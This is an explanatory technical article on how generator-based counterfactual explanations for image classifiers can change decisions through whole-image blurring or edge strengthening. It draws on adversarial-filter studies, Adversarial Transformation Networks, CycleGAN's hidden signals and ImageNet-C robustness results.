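# Whole-image blurring and edge strengthening as shortcuts in generator-made counterfactual explanations

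## Counterfactual images and the generators that make them

An image classifier is a program, now nearly always a neural network, that takes an image and returns one class from a fixed list, usually with a probability for each class. A counterfactual explanation shows how an image would have to change for the classifier to decide differently. It is a second image, similar to the first, that the classifier puts in another class. Comparing the two should help a person learn something about what the decision depended on. Researchers often train another neural network, called a generator, to make these images. However, a generator can change the decision by blurring the whole image or strengthening its edges, which doesn't show which features of the scene matter.

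Take a classifier that sorts photographs of faces into "smiling" and "not smiling", and a photograph of a grinning woman that it calls "smiling". Suppose someone makes two altered copies. In the first her mouth has closed and its corners have dropped, and everything else is as it was. In the second she has the same grin as before, but the whole picture is slightly out of focus. The classifier answers "not smiling" to both. The first copy suggests that the classifier goes by the mouth. It is much harder to say what the second suggests. (The blurred face is an illustration, not a published result. Altered mouths do occur in practice: Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, show one that runs the other way, from "not smiling" to "smiling".)

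### The search problem

The explained classifier is the trained model whose decisions we want to understand. Its weights stay frozen throughout. F(x) is the class it assigns to an image x. Each image is a point in a space with one dimension for each pixel value, so the space of 128 by 128 colour images has 49,152 dimensions. The classifier divides this space into regions, one or more for each class, and the surface between the regions is its decision boundary. A counterfactual image x' is a changed version of x that lies on the other side of this boundary.

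There are a great many such images, so the definition needs something to choose between them. Bender, Herrmann and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers*, give the usual form, which for any number of classes is:

$$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad F(x') \neq F(x) \;\text{ and }\; x' \in \mathcal{M}$$

Here d is a measure of distance between images, and M is the data manifold, the set of images that could plausibly occur in the data. A photograph of a frowning stranger would solve the problem if the distance term were removed. The manifold condition is needed because the change may otherwise be only a faint pattern of noise. *CounterFlow* (Sevellec, Fromont and colleagues, 2026) points out that the formula Wachter and colleagues proposed in 2017, which has no manifold condition, describes an adversarial example, meaning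 an input altered so that a classifier errs although the correct label has not changed. The *CounterFlow* version requires the probability density of real images of the target class to exceed a small constant ε at x'. Nobody knows that density for photographs, so in practice a model trained on real images has to stand in for it.

Oueslati, Kirilenko and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Diffusion Models*, call the three requirements validity (the prediction changes), proximity (the change is small) and plausibility (the result looks real). They also describe how to turn the problem into one a computer can optimise, by replacing the condition on the prediction with a penalty and minimising the distance plus λ times the penalty. This changes the problem slightly, because the search no longer has to satisfy the condition and can accept a larger penalty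 in exchange for a smaller distance, or the reverse.

Even an exact solution may not be a good explanation. Bender and colleagues imagine a face on the boundary between "smiling" and "serious". The smallest change that moves it across the boundary may be a faint change to a combination of unrelated pixels. They would prefer one feature, such as the mouth, to change decisively while the rest stays the same, even though that counterfactual image is further from the original.

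### One search for each image, or one generator for all of them

The older approach searches for a counterfactual separately for each image. The program starts from the image x, computes how small changes would affect the classifier's output, adjusts the image accordingly, and repeats until the predicted class changes. *LeapFactual* (2025) distinguishes these optimisation-based methods from methods that train a generative model conditioned on the classifier's output, so that the model incorporates what the classifier has learned.

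Searching for a counterfactual separately for each image is slow, particularly when a diffusion model (a network that produces images by removing noise in many small steps) keeps the result realistic. Oueslati and colleagues count around 1,800 steps per counterfactual image for DiME, a well-known method of this kind. Guo, Christensen and colleagues (2026) argue in *MaskDiME* that diffusion methods also lack precise control over where the image changes. Their method edits only the regions that matter for the decision and runs more than 30 times faster than their baseline.

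An explanation generator G is trained on many images, with its weights adjusted until its outputs change the explained classifier's prediction. It can then turn any input into a counterfactual image in one pass. Zhao (2020), in *Fast Real-time Counterfactual Explanations*, measured about 201 images per second for such a generator, against 63 for a method that runs gradient descent on each image and 6 for one that searches exhaustively for patches to swap. These figures exclude the generator's training time, as Zhao acknowledges. ExplainGAN, Progressive Exaggeration and StylEx also use trained generators. CounterFlow uses one trained model for all pairs of classes, but it moves each image towards the target in a series of small steps (40 in the tests) rather than in one pass.

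Most of these systems use models from ordinary image synthesis. In *Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Kirilenko, Barbiero and colleagues survey three kinds: variational autoencoders, which compress an image to a short code and rebuild the image from it; diffusion models; and generative adversarial networks (GANs). In a GAN, the generator learns to produce images that a second network, the discriminator, mistakes for real photographs, while the discriminator learns to tell the two apart.

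A search run on a single image can find a change that suits only that image. A generator uses the same weights for every image in the collection, and training favors whatever lowers its average loss across them.

### What the training loss rewards

The loss functions of explanation generators differ in detail, but most fit a pattern with three terms:

$$L = L_{\text{flip}} + a\,L_{\text{distance}} + b\,L_{\text{realism}}$$

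The constants a and b set how much the second and third terms count relative to the first. Training adjusts the generator's weights to minimize the average of L over the training images.

L_flip is typically the negative logarithm of the probability that the explained classifier assigns to the target class for G(x). The term is about 3 when the probability is 0.05 and about 0.05 when it is 0.95. Any change to the image that raises this probability lowers L_flip. L_distance is often the average absolute difference between the pixels of x and G(x), so it is lower when pixel values change less. L_realism usually comes from a discriminator and is low for images that the discriminator cannot distinguish from real ones.

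In *Conditional Generative Models for Counterfactual Explanations*, Van Looveren, Klaise and colleagues (2021) use a loss of this form for faces. They use CelebA, a public collection of more than 200,000 face photographs, and divide it into four classes by whether the person is young and whether the person smiles. The generator receives the photograph, the current prediction and the target. The realism term of the loss includes a GAN loss and cycle consistency, which requires the generator to be able to turn the counterfactual image back into the original.

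None of the three terms rewards a change that a person could name, such as "the mouth closed". Nor does any of them favour altering the feature that the classifier relied on for this photograph over another change that moves the same probability. The realism term can carry only coarse information about the explained classifier. Van Looveren and colleagues give their discriminator the classifier's prediction along with each real photograph, and the target class along with each counterfactual image. The discriminator can therefore learn what photographs in each predicted class tend to look like, but those labels do not identify the features that led the classifier to its predictions. In *Looking in the Mirror*, Chowdhury, Phan and colleagues (2025) make a related complaint that many methods rely on additional encoders and generative models for plausible images and neglect the classifier's own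 feature space and decision boundaries.

The usual score, the flip rate, also doesn't show what a method changed in the images. It is the share of attempted images whose predicted class the generator or search method changes. On CIFAR-10, a set of tiny colour pictures of ten kinds of object, CounterFlow reached a flip rate of 100 per cent and the per-image diffusion method FastDiME only 16, so the methods differ greatly in how often they work. Sevellec and colleagues also followed the classifier's prediction along CounterFlow's path from original to counterfactual. In most of their examples the class flipped early, after much less change than a believable explanation needed, and the rest of the path made the picture a convincing member of its new class.

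Two papers are relevant to what generators do with this freedom. Zhao adds a separate penalty on the size of the change because without it "the generator will tend to perturb the whole query image", but reports no run without the penalty to test this. Van Looveren and colleagues compare their generator with a rival called BIN and find that BIN adds much the same smile effect to every face. BIN scored 96.56 and their own generator 5.76 on the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of two sets of images and is lower when they are more alike. This evidence comes from the makers of a competing system, and the effect is a smile rather than a blur, but it is an observed case of a trained explanation generator making roughly the same change to every image.

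### Blurring, sharpening and spatial frequency

The simplest change to apply to every image is a global transformation, which performs one operation across the whole image. Blurring and sharpening are the two that matter most here. Both are filters, which compute each new pixel from the old pixels around it by a fixed rule.

A blur B(x) replaces every pixel by a local weighted average. In a Gaussian blur the weights follow a bell curve centred on the pixel, and the width of the curve, σ, sets how far the averaging reaches. Sharpening uses the same ingredient. The difference x − B(x) holds whatever the averaging removed, which is mostly edges and fine texture, and adding some of it back on top of the original strengthens them:

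$$S(x) = x + c\,\bigl(x - B(x)\bigr), \qquad c > 0$$

For example, a row of six pixels with brightness values 10, 10, 10, 20, 20, 20 has one edge in the middle. If B averages each pixel equally with its two neighbours, the blurred row is 10, 10, 13.3, 16.7, 20, 20, and the step becomes a ramp. With c = 1, the sharpened row is 10, 10, 6.7, 23.3, 20, 20. The dark side of the edge is darker and the bright side brighter, while the flat stretches are unchanged. Setting c = −1 gives back B(x), so the sign of c determines whether the formula blurs or sharpens.

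Spatial frequency, the rate at which brightness varies across an image, gives a more general description of blurring and sharpening. Fine detail and sharp edges have high frequencies, while smooth areas such as a cheek or a clear sky have low ones. Any image is a sum of wavy patterns of different frequencies, and a filter of this kind multiplies the strength of each pattern by a fixed factor. For a Gaussian blur the factor is exp(−2π²σ²/p²), where p is the wavelength in pixels. With σ = 2, stripes that repeat every 4 pixels keep less than 1 per cent of their strength, and stripes that repeat every 32 pixels keep about 93 per cent. Sharpening with c = 1 nearly doubles the strength of the fine stripes and increases that of the broad ones by only about 7 per cent.

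So neither filter uses any information about mouths or other objects. Each acts on frequencies in the same way across the whole picture. The visible result varies from place to place because hair, for example, has far more fine detail than a plain wall.

### Methods that blur on purpose

Some attribution methods also use blur, but to remove part of an image. Attribution methods map the regions a decision depended on, and one way to make such a map is to remove a region and see whether the score drops. Other pixels have to take the removed region's place. Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, considered a constant colour, random noise and a Gaussian blur with σ up to 10 pixels. Their method looks for the smallest region that makes the class score collapse when blurred, an objective *Explaining by Removing* (2020) describes as reducing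 the classification probability "while blurring only a small part of the image". *Interpreting Undesirable Pixels for Image Classification on Black-Box Models* (2019) describes a variant that finds regions whose blurring raises the score of a chosen target class.

In all of these, the experimenter chooses the blur beforehand as a tool, and the finding is the location. An explanation generator can produce blur that nobody chose, and the viewer then takes the blur itself for the finding.

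The attribution literature is useful all the same, because people there have had to ask how classifiers react to blurred pictures. Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, argue that blurred regions lie far from the data the classifier learned from, so the method ends up measuring responses to strange images. They fill the region with plausible content from a generative model. Agarwal and Nguyen, in *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models*, compared the options on 1,000 photographs of birds. A standard classifier named 92.3 per cent of the originals correctly. With the bird blurred it still got 26.4 per cent right, with the bird greyed out 13.3, and with the bird replaced by generated background 8.9. They also blurred entire images, 2,000 of them, and the average confidence in the correct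 class was still 0.32. A heavy blur, then, is by no means certain to change a decision. (That was one fixed blur, applied to every image alike; a generator can adjust its own until the classifier gives way.)

Fong and Vedaldi also ran into a milder version of the generator's problem. When they let the mask take any shape, the optimisation drew structured swirls along the rim of a cup instead of covering up the cup. In another picture, it put sharp artefacts in the sky and left alone the pole it should have deleted. They fixed this by forcing the mask to be coarse and smooth and by shifting it randomly during the optimisation.

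### Explainer shortcut and spurious cue

When a counterfactual image shows an irrelevant change, the problem may be in the classifier or in the explainer.

Delzer and Bender built a faulty classifier by training it on CelebA photographs with a watermark in the bottom right corner. They usually made the watermark bolder when the person was smiling, and the classifier learned to use it. Heatmaps of its decisions show that a bold watermark counted towards "smiling", sometimes so strongly that the shape of the mouth played no part. A counterfactual explainer applied to this classifier changed the mouth in one face, but in another it left the mouth the same and made the watermark more opaque.

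The watermark is a spurious cue, meaning a feature that the explained classifier itself relies on although it is irrelevant to the task. Delzer and Bender call the watermark counterfactual "false" because the person in it is still not smiling. But the counterfactual is faithful to the classifier. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation describes what the explained classifier actually responds to. The counterfactual is also valuable, because it exposes a fault that would not be visible in accuracy figures on similar data. Bender and colleagues likewise argue that an ugly counterfactual image that correctly reveals the features in use is worth more than an attractive one that doesn't.

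An explainer shortcut is an image change that satisfies the generator's training objective without showing which features of the scene the classifier uses. It is a fault of the generator, and the classifier may be sound. Most of the literature, including Delzer and Bender, instead uses "shortcut" for what a classifier learns from a spurious cue. No published study seems to be devoted to explainer shortcuts that consist of blurring or edge strengthening. The closest documented case comes from generators trained to attack classifiers.

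The blurred face from the beginning could reveal a cue the classifier learned, or it could mislead viewers about what the classifier uses. Suppose the training photographs of unsmiling people came from a cheaper camera and were a little soft. A classifier could learn softness as a sign of "not smiling", and the blurred copy would then correctly reveal a spurious cue. Now suppose the photographs were all equally sharp and the classifier relies on the corners of the mouth and the creases around the eyes. Blurring the whole image smears those details, which weakens the evidence for a smile and flips the answer. The generator has met its objective, but a viewer who concludes that the classifier uses focus to detect smiles is wrong. The blurred copies in the two cases could be identical pixel for pixel, so looking more carefully at the counterfactual image will not settle which case it is.

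## How training leads a generator to blur an image or strengthen its edges

For some classifiers a blur is the cheapest way to change the decision. A row of nine pixels is enough to show why.

### A nine-pixel example

The row has brightness 0.25 three times, 0.75 three times and 0.25 three times, so it shows a bright bar on a darker background. Suppose the classifier adds up the squared differences between neighbouring pixels,

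$$E(x) = \sum_{i=1}^{8} (x_{i+1} - x_i)^2$$

and answers "bar" if this score is above 0.3 and "plain" otherwise. Only the two ends of the bar contribute, 0.25 each. The score is 0.5 and the answer is "bar".

A person drawing a counterfactual would probably erase the bar by setting the middle three pixels to 0.25, which lowers the score to 0. Each of the three pixels changes by 0.5, so the squared pixel distance is 0.75.

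Blurring the row instead, with weights 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4 and the end pixels repeated beyond the ends, gives 0.25, 0.25, 0.375, 0.625, 0.75, 0.625, 0.375, 0.25, 0.25. The bar is still clearly visible, but the score falls to 0.1875, which changes the class to "plain". Four pixels change by 0.125 each, so the squared distance is only 0.0625, a twelfth of the squared distance for the previous edit.

Sharpening with c = 1 also incurs a penalty of 0.0625, and it raises the score to 1.1875. The classifier already labels this row "bar", so sharpening helps only with fainter bars. For example, a bar only 0.3 brighter than its background scores 0.18, which counts as "plain", and sharpening raises the score to about 0.43.

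The figure of a twelfth somewhat overstates the blur's advantage, because erasing the bar completely changes the score more than is needed to reach the threshold. Fading the bar until the score just reaches 0.3 gives a penalty of about 0.038. A blur of roughly half strength reaches the same score with a penalty of about 0.015, which is smaller by a factor of 2.5. The blur's advantage also depends on how distance is measured. With absolute differences instead of squared ones, as in Zhao's penalty on the size of the change, the penalty is 1.5 for erasing the bar and 0.5 for the full blur.

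The gradient of the score explains the blur's advantage. Differentiating E gives, for every pixel away from the ends,

$$\frac{\partial E}{\partial x_i} = 2\,(2x_i - x_{i-1} - x_{i+1}) = 8\,\bigl(x_i - B(x)_i\bigr)$$

and the end pixels obey the same rule. The gradient is the direction in which a small change of fixed squared size raises the score most. Here it is a multiple of x − B(x), which is exactly what sharpening adds to an image and blurring takes away. One gradient step of size 1/8 downhill from the original row lands on the blurred row, and one step uphill lands on the sharpened row. No small change lowers this score more cheaply than a slight blur.

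This classifier was built to respond to edges, so the example cannot show that real classifiers, which are sensitive to spatial frequency but also to much else, behave the same way. The example also leaves out how the distance penalty for blurring grows with the number of edges. Softening each edge of this height adds 0.03125 to the distance term, whether or not that edge affects the classifier's output. In a longer row with 24 such edges, blurring everything would add as much as erasing one bar. A photograph has many edges, and closing a mouth changes only a small part of it. The distance term can therefore favour either blurring the photograph or closing the mouth, depending on how much fine detail the photograph has and how strongly the classifier relies on that detail.

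The row supports Bender and colleagues' warning against aiming only for a small change, because nobody would guess from the blurred version that the classifier was checking for a bar.

### Why one filter suits a generator

Training also leads a generator to blur images because the same weights have to handle every image in the training set.

To erase the bar, a generator must locate it, determine its width and fill it with the brightness of the background. If the bar moves two pixels to the left, different pixels have to change. If the bar is twice as wide, the penalty for erasing it is 1.5. The blur is the same operation in every case, and its penalty stays at 0.0625. It can't raise the score of any row, because it weakens each of the wavy patterns that make up the row or leaves it unchanged. A generator that has learned only this blur therefore makes progress on every "bar" row, though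 it won't flip all of them. A bar 0.7 brighter than its background scores 0.98 before the blur and about 0.37 after it, so that row would need a stronger blur.

Most image generators are also convolutional networks. A convolutional layer computes each new pixel from a small neighbourhood of old ones, using the same weights at every position. Blurring and sharpening work the same way. One layer can blur an image using nine weights for a 3 by 3 neighbourhood, whereas closing a mouth takes several layers to detect the mouth and then draw a different one. The generator therefore probably learns to blur sooner, although no one appears to have checked this by observing an explanation generator during training.

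There is good evidence that such a simple change can alter a classifier's decision on many images. In *Almost for Free*, Warnecke and Rieck (2026) attacked three well-known photograph classifiers with a single learned filter. They added to each image x a filtered copy of itself, x∗k, where k holds nine weights for each colour channel in the smallest version, and adjusted k to maximise the classifiers' errors. With 100 training images, the filter changed 56 per cent of VGG-13's decisions. An untrained standard edge filter changed 27 per cent at the same strength. The abstract gives success rates of 30 to 80 per cent for filters of this size, but the introduction gives 45 to 94 per cent, so the exact range is unclear. The strength was considerable, as the typical pixel moved by about a tenth of the full brightness range.

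Training produced filters that were neither plain blurs nor plain sharpeners. In one that Warnecke and Rieck print in full, the centre and corner weights are negative, the other four are positive, and all nine sum to only about 0.1, so the filter leaves flat areas nearly unchanged and acts on edges and texture. They note that it resembles the Laplacian of Gaussian, a classic edge detector. Ordinary blurring filters also caused errors, but fewer for the same amount of change. In a separate test without training, they took edges from a standard detector and either subtracted them from the image or added them to it. Subtracting worked only slightly better. Random noise of the same strength did better than the edge changes on one classifier, equally well on another and slightly worse on the third, so edges were not a special weakness in that test.

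Applying one filter to every image also tends to change different images to the same class. ResNet-50, another of the three classifiers, has 1,000 classes, yet under a weak 5 by 5 filter, 39.1 per cent of the images whose class changed became "window screen". Presumably the filter left a fine mesh over the picture. An explanation generator that worked like this would add a similar mesh to images of dogs, buses and teapots, so users would learn something about how the classifier recognises window screens but not how it recognises the objects in the original images.

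These filters are attacks, and Warnecke and Rieck fixed their form beforehand. The same is true of *EdgeFool* (Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro, 2019), which misled ResNet-50 on more than 99 per cent of images by making their details look enhanced. Its network splits an image into a smooth part and a detail part, and a fixed formula then amplifies the detail. In a follow-up, *Semantically Adversarial Learnable Filters*, Shamsabadi, Oh and Cavallaro (2020) trained a network to imitate a chosen filter, such as detail enhancement or a brightness correction, while changing the class. Because the designers built in the sharpening both times, the results show that an image can look sharpened and have a new class, but not that a generator would learn to sharpen on its own.

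### Adversarial Transformation Networks

For a generator that was free to choose its own changes, the closest documented case dates from 2017. Baluja and Fischer (2017), in *Adversarial Transformation Networks*, trained networks to turn any image into an adversarial example in one pass. Earlier attacks had computed each change separately. The aim was to fool a classifier, not to explain one, but the training is that of an explanation generator without the realism term:

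$$\min_{\theta} \sum_{x} \; \beta\, L_X\bigl(g_\theta(x),\, x\bigr) + L_Y\bigl(f(g_\theta(x)),\, f(x)\bigr)$$

Here f is the frozen classifier and g is the generator, with weights θ. L_X measures how much the pixels have changed, and β sets how much that change counts. L_Y compares the classifier's output for the changed image with a desired output, which Baluja and Fischer made by taking the original probabilities, setting the target class to 1.5 times the highest of them, and rescaling the list to sum to one. If the classifier gave three classes probabilities of 0.80, 0.15 and 0.05 and the third was the target, the desired output would be about 0.37, 0.07 and 0.56. So the generator had to make the classifier rank the target first and keep the other classes in their original order. Most explanation generators don't have to preserve that order.

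Two kinds of generator were built. An autoencoding network rebuilds the whole image with the change included. A perturbation network produces only a pattern, which is added to the original image.

The first experiments used MNIST, a collection of small grey images of handwritten digits. Baluja and Fischer trained five classifiers with accuracies between 98.5 and 99.1 per cent. They attacked one of these with autoencoding networks, using a separate network for each target digit and testing three architectures and three values of β. At β = 0.010, the networks made the classifier choose the target digit for 62 to 69 per cent of images, depending on the architecture. At 0.001 they succeeded for 89 to 96 per cent, but the digits looked less like the originals. In most successful cases (92 to 98 per cent), the classifier still ranked the true digit second. Giving the generators access to the classifier's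 internal activations made little difference to the success rate, though it helped to keep the true digit second.

The changed digits mostly kept their shape, and the background stayed empty, without the speckled noise of many earlier attacks. Typically, patches of the light strokes became darker. In several digits the vertical strokes stood out more, especially when the target was 1, which is itself a vertical stroke. This is edge strengthening of a sort, but it is selective, and a human reader can make sense of it when the target is 1. For other digits, Baluja and Fischer found it harder to see a pattern in what the networks emphasised or suppressed.

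They also ran 1,000 digits through the ten networks in sequence, with each network working on the previous one's output. All ten networks succeeded on 741 digits, compared with 283 when each network started from the original. The digits faded along the way, and most were unrecognisable by the ninth step. Each network had weakened the old digit and added a few pixels of its own. Like blurring, weakening whatever is in the image works on any input.

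The changes often failed against classifiers other than the one under attack. One set of generators fooled the classifier it was trained against on 82.5 per cent of images, but fooled the other four on only 7.7 to 28.9 per cent. The classifier with the same architecture but different starting weights was no easier to fool than the rest, at 15.7 per cent. (The paper lists these figures under its second architecture, but its main results list 82.5 per cent under the third, so one of the labels is probably wrong.) When Baluja and Fischer trained a generator against three classifiers at once, with β at 0.005, it succeeded on 83 to 94 per cent of images against those three, and on 35 and 64 per cent against the two it was not trained against.

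The second set of experiments used ImageNet, a collection of 1.2 million photographs in 1,000 classes, and Inception ResNet v2, a strong classifier at the time. Baluja and Fischer chose four target classes and trained five generators for each. The table gives the percentage of 1,000 test photographs that the classifier assigned to the target class.

| Generator's output | Architecture | Binoculars | Soccer ball | Volcano | Zebra |
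|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rebuilt image | Early layers of the classifier, then enlarging layers | 83.0 | 92.1 | 88.1 | 88.2 |
| Rebuilt image | Convolutions with smooth resizing | 69.8 | 61.4 | 91.1 | 80.2 |
| Rebuilt image | Convolutions, then enlarging layers | 56.6 | 75.0 | 87.3 | 79.1 |
| Added pattern | Early layers of the classifier, then enlarging layers | 66.0 | 56.5 | 0.2 | 43.2 |
| Added pattern | Convolutions, then fully connected layers | 79.9 | 78.8 | 0.0 | 85.6 |

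The perturbation networks failed completely on volcanoes, which is odd, since volcano was the class Baluja and Fischer had used to tune the settings. Where these networks worked, they largely ignored the input and added nearly the same pattern to every photograph, concentrated along the borders of the picture or in its corners. With soccer ball as the target, one of them put the ghost of a soccer ball in the same spot each time. That network's last layer has a separate weight for every pixel and colour, so it can store a picture and paste it in. A generator need not be purely convolutional, then, to settle on one change for all images, but the architecture influences what the change looks like. (Among explanation generators, the nearest parallel is the smile that Van Looveren and colleagues saw BIN add to every face.)

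The autoencoding networks, by contrast, all removed high frequencies from the photographs. The version with smooth resizing produced very smooth images, while the other two left faint checkerboards, a common fault of layers that enlarge an image. In many places, new high frequencies that carried the adversarial signal replaced the original ones. In a photograph of a dog against the sky, many of the networks barely changed the sky but substantially changed the area around the edges of the dog's face. In a photograph of a space shuttle, a network with zebra as its target made the lines on the tarmac darker and more organic. Baluja and Fischer found these lines somewhat reminiscent of stripes, but added that no human would take the picture for a zebra.

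### Blur as cause and blur as by-product

In the nine-pixel example, the blur flips the class, but it is much less clear that the smoothing in Baluja and Fischer's photographs did the same.

Some researchers attribute the blurring to their networks' architecture and reconstruction loss. Their autoencoding networks shrink the image and enlarge it again, which loses the exact position of edges. If a bright bar is equally likely to begin at the fourth or fifth pixel, for example, the fourth pixel could be either 0.75 or 0.25. Outputting either value gives an average squared error of 0.125, while outputting 0.5 gives an error of 0.0625 every time. Minimizing the loss therefore produces a ramp instead of a sharp edge. The classifier plays no part in this, so an autoencoder with no adversarial purpose would blur for the same reason.

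Baluja and Fischer also suggest that the networks place the adversarial signal near edges because the error there is already high. Their pictures show this placement, but the explanation is not fully convincing. With a squared error, a deliberate change of size p adds p² to the average loss whether or not the pixel already has an unpredictable error, provided that error averages to zero. A change at the edge of the dog's face would therefore add as much loss as the same change in the sky. Perhaps the networks favor edges because the classifier responds more to changes there.

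A better reason to doubt that the blur decided the outcome is that the same architecture, with the same tendency to smooth, could get photographs classified as any of four targets (binoculars, soccer ball, volcano or zebra), depending on its training. Blur alone would move a given photograph to the same class whatever the target, so something else in the image must have selected the class. The MNIST transfer results fit this too, although they come from digits, because a general loss of detail would be unlikely to be so specific to one classifier. The blur may still have helped by weakening the evidence for the original class. Baluja and Fischer report no run with the adversarial term switched off, which would have shown how often smoothing alone changed the decision.

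The argument from targets does not apply when the classifier has only two classes. For a classifier of smiling and unsmiling faces, weakening the evidence for one class is the same as reaching the other, so a blur alone could change the prediction. Many published counterfactuals are for two-class classifiers.

A counterfactual image can be visibly blurred for two reasons. The generator may have learned in training that blurring changes the prediction, or it may be unable to reproduce fine detail while a different and possibly invisible change flips the class. In the second case, it would be wrong to conclude that the classifier responds to blur, even as a description of the shortcut. Applying the same blur alone to the original photograph and checking the prediction would help to tell the two cases apart.

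The cause of strengthened edges is easier to identify than the cause of blur, because a squared reconstruction loss favours smoothing and never sharpening. If a generator's output has visibly stronger edges than its input, the cause must be the flip term, the discriminator or an artefact such as the checkerboards.

### Signals hidden by CycleGAN

The invisible change in the second case has been observed in practice. In *CycleGAN, a Master of Steganography*, Chu, Zhmoginov and Sandler (2017) found hidden information in a generator's images. CycleGAN is a pair of generators that translate between two kinds of picture. In this case, one turns aerial photographs into street maps and the other turns maps into photographs. Training requires that a photograph survive the round trip. Van Looveren and colleagues and Zhao also use this requirement, called cycle consistency, in their explanation generators.

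Chu and colleagues noticed that the round trip worked too well. One photograph had a pattern of black dots on a white roof. The map showed that area as solid grey, but the dots came back in the reconstructed photograph. When they amplified the map's contrast, they found that the grey area contained a faint pattern of fine detail that real maps lack. Adding random noise of only 3 brightness levels out of 256 did nearly the maximum damage to the reconstruction, as did saving the map as a compressed JPEG file. Noise that varied more slowly across the picture (with a correlation length of 2 pixels or more) did almost no harm. The map therefore carried the information in its high frequencies, at an amplitude too low to see.

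The reason is similar to the one behind explainer shortcuts. Cycle consistency requires the photograph to be recoverable from the map, but an ordinary map contains too little information for this, since many different roofs correspond to the same grey rectangle. The generator can meet the requirement by hiding the missing information in the map, because the loss rewards recovery of the photograph regardless of how the map encodes it.

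CycleGAN differs from a generator that flips a class in two ways. First, its hidden signal helped complete the round trip and had nothing to do with a classifier's decision. Second, both CycleGAN generators were in training, and Chu and colleagues found that the one that took the maps as input became steadily more sensitive to tiny changes, as if the two were cooperating. A classifier being explained is frozen and cannot adapt in this way. But Chu and colleagues also point out that CycleGAN's training resembles a continual adversarial attack by one network on the other, and frozen classifiers are easy to attack with faint signals.

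The cycle-consistency term is therefore weaker protection for explanation generators than it looks. It is meant to stop the generator from discarding the original picture, but a generator could visibly blur a face, keep enough detail in a faint pattern to reverse the blur during reconstruction, and incur only a small penalty. No one seems to have documented a generator doing both, so this remains an inference from the maps.

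In *Scientific Discovery by Generating Counterfactuals using Image Translation*, Narayanaswamy, Venugopalan and colleagues at Google (2020) used CycleGAN to study how a classifier recognised diabetic macular edema, a swelling at the centre of the retina, in photographs of the eye. They trained the generator without the classifier, citing Chu and colleagues for the concern that a generator trained with it could encode class information directly in the image. They used the classifier only afterwards, to check that the translated images changed its predictions. To address blur that arises as a by-product, they gave the generator a direct path from input to output, which lets it copy pixels unchanged and keep fine detail without having to rebuild it.

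Their generator changed the yellow deposits that doctors already look for, but it also made the centre of the retina slightly brighter or darker. The brightness change became visible only when they applied the generator several times in a row, although one application seemed to be enough to change the classifier's output. To find out whether brightness was a real signal, they trained simple models on only the average colours in ten circles around the centre of the retina. The best of these scored 76.3, compared with 50 for guessing and 84.7 for the full classifier, so a faint change is not necessarily a shortcut.

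A generator trained without a classifier learns how two groups of images differ, but a given classifier may use only some of those differences. Zia, Nisar and Murtaza (2023) deliberately accept this limitation in *Counterfactual Explanation and Instance-Generation using Cycle-Consistent Generative Adversarial Networks*. Their system turns a diseased scan into a healthy one without using a classifier, because they want to show all the signs of disease and not just those that affect a classifier's decision. The system isn't trained to change a classifier's decision, so training doesn't favor shortcuts for doing that, but the system doesn't explain a classifier either.

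### What people have seen explanation generators do

No preprint, including those from 2025 and 2026, seems to describe an explanation generator that changes the class by blurring or sharpening the whole image. The failure may be rare, or researchers may notice it during development, adjust the loss and never report it. It may also be that nobody has measured the frequency content of published counterfactuals.

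*Counterfactual Explanation and Causal Inference in Service of Robustness in Robot Control* (2020) describes an explanation generator with nearly the same ingredients as Baluja and Fischer's autoencoding networks. It turns a 0 into an 8, or a face without sunglasses into one with them, in a single pass. For digits, it uses convolutional layers, enlarging layers and mean squared error as the distance. The averaging argument applies to it unchanged, so some smoothing would be unsurprising whatever the classifier responds to.

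Zhao discusses the danger most openly. He warns that an unpenalised generator would alter the whole image, and also asks whether training against the classifier's output might produce adversarial examples. Zhao reports that in practice it did not, and credits the discriminator and the pressure towards natural-looking images, but gives no figures to support this. The published experiments used only handwritten digits, letters and Chinese characters, where a needless change to the background is easy to spot and there is little texture to blur. Zhao also tried photographs of birds, where the method did worse, but gives no details of how it failed.

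The closest recent finding comes from *Towards Fast and Disentangled Counterfactuals for Visual Foundation Models* (2026), which compares several methods on faces, each of which searches separately for every image. DiME and a related method, ACE, flipped most samples through faint, low-contrast changes, and the paper attributes their low rates of non-adversarial flips to this. The method of Bender and colleagues flipped classes reliably, but often by adding masks and textures that did not belong on a face. These changes are not blurring or sharpening, but they show that explainers that use a realistic image model can still change decisions in ways that reveal little about hair or mouths.

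## Why classifiers respond to blur and edge strength

Blurring a photograph removes much of the information an ordinary classifier uses to recognise it, so a generator that learns to blur exploits a real property of the classifier. Researchers measured this property in detail in 2018 and 2019, mostly because they worried about how classifiers would perform in bad weather or with poor cameras.

### Accuracy on blurred photographs

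*Benchmarking Neural Network Robustness to Common Corruptions and Perturbations* (Hendrycks and Dietterich, 2019) introduced ImageNet-C, which applies 15 kinds of damage, each at five strengths, to ImageNet's validation photographs. Four are blurs, which imitate an unfocused lens, frosted glass, a shaking camera and a camera moving quickly towards the object. Hendrycks and Dietterich tested classifiers trained only on clean photographs.

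ResNet-50 misclassified 23.9 per cent of the clean photographs. Averaged over the five strengths, it misclassified about 62 per cent of the unfocused photographs, 61 per cent of those with motion blur, 64 per cent with zoom blur and 74 per cent behind frosted glass. (Hendrycks and Dietterich give each network's errors as a percentage of those of AlexNet, a network from 2012. These figures come from multiplying by AlexNet's own error rates.)

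A photograph can go from a right answer to a wrong one only if the prediction changes, so the share of predictions that changed must be at least as large as the increase in the error rate. The unfocused-lens blur therefore changed at least 38 per cent of ResNet-50's predictions, and the frosted-glass blur at least 50 per cent. Nobody had tuned these blurs to the classifier or to the photograph, but a generator could tune its blur to both.

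Networks that were more accurate on clean photographs were little better at withstanding blur. AlexNet misclassified 43.5 per cent of clean photographs, far more than ResNet-50, but blur from an unfocused lens raised both networks' error rates by about 38 percentage points. The other three blurs raised ResNet-50's error rate more than AlexNet's. Some larger networks did better on the benchmark's overall score, where AlexNet gets 100 and lower is better. ResNet-50 scored 76.7, and the much larger ResNeXt-101 scored 62.2.

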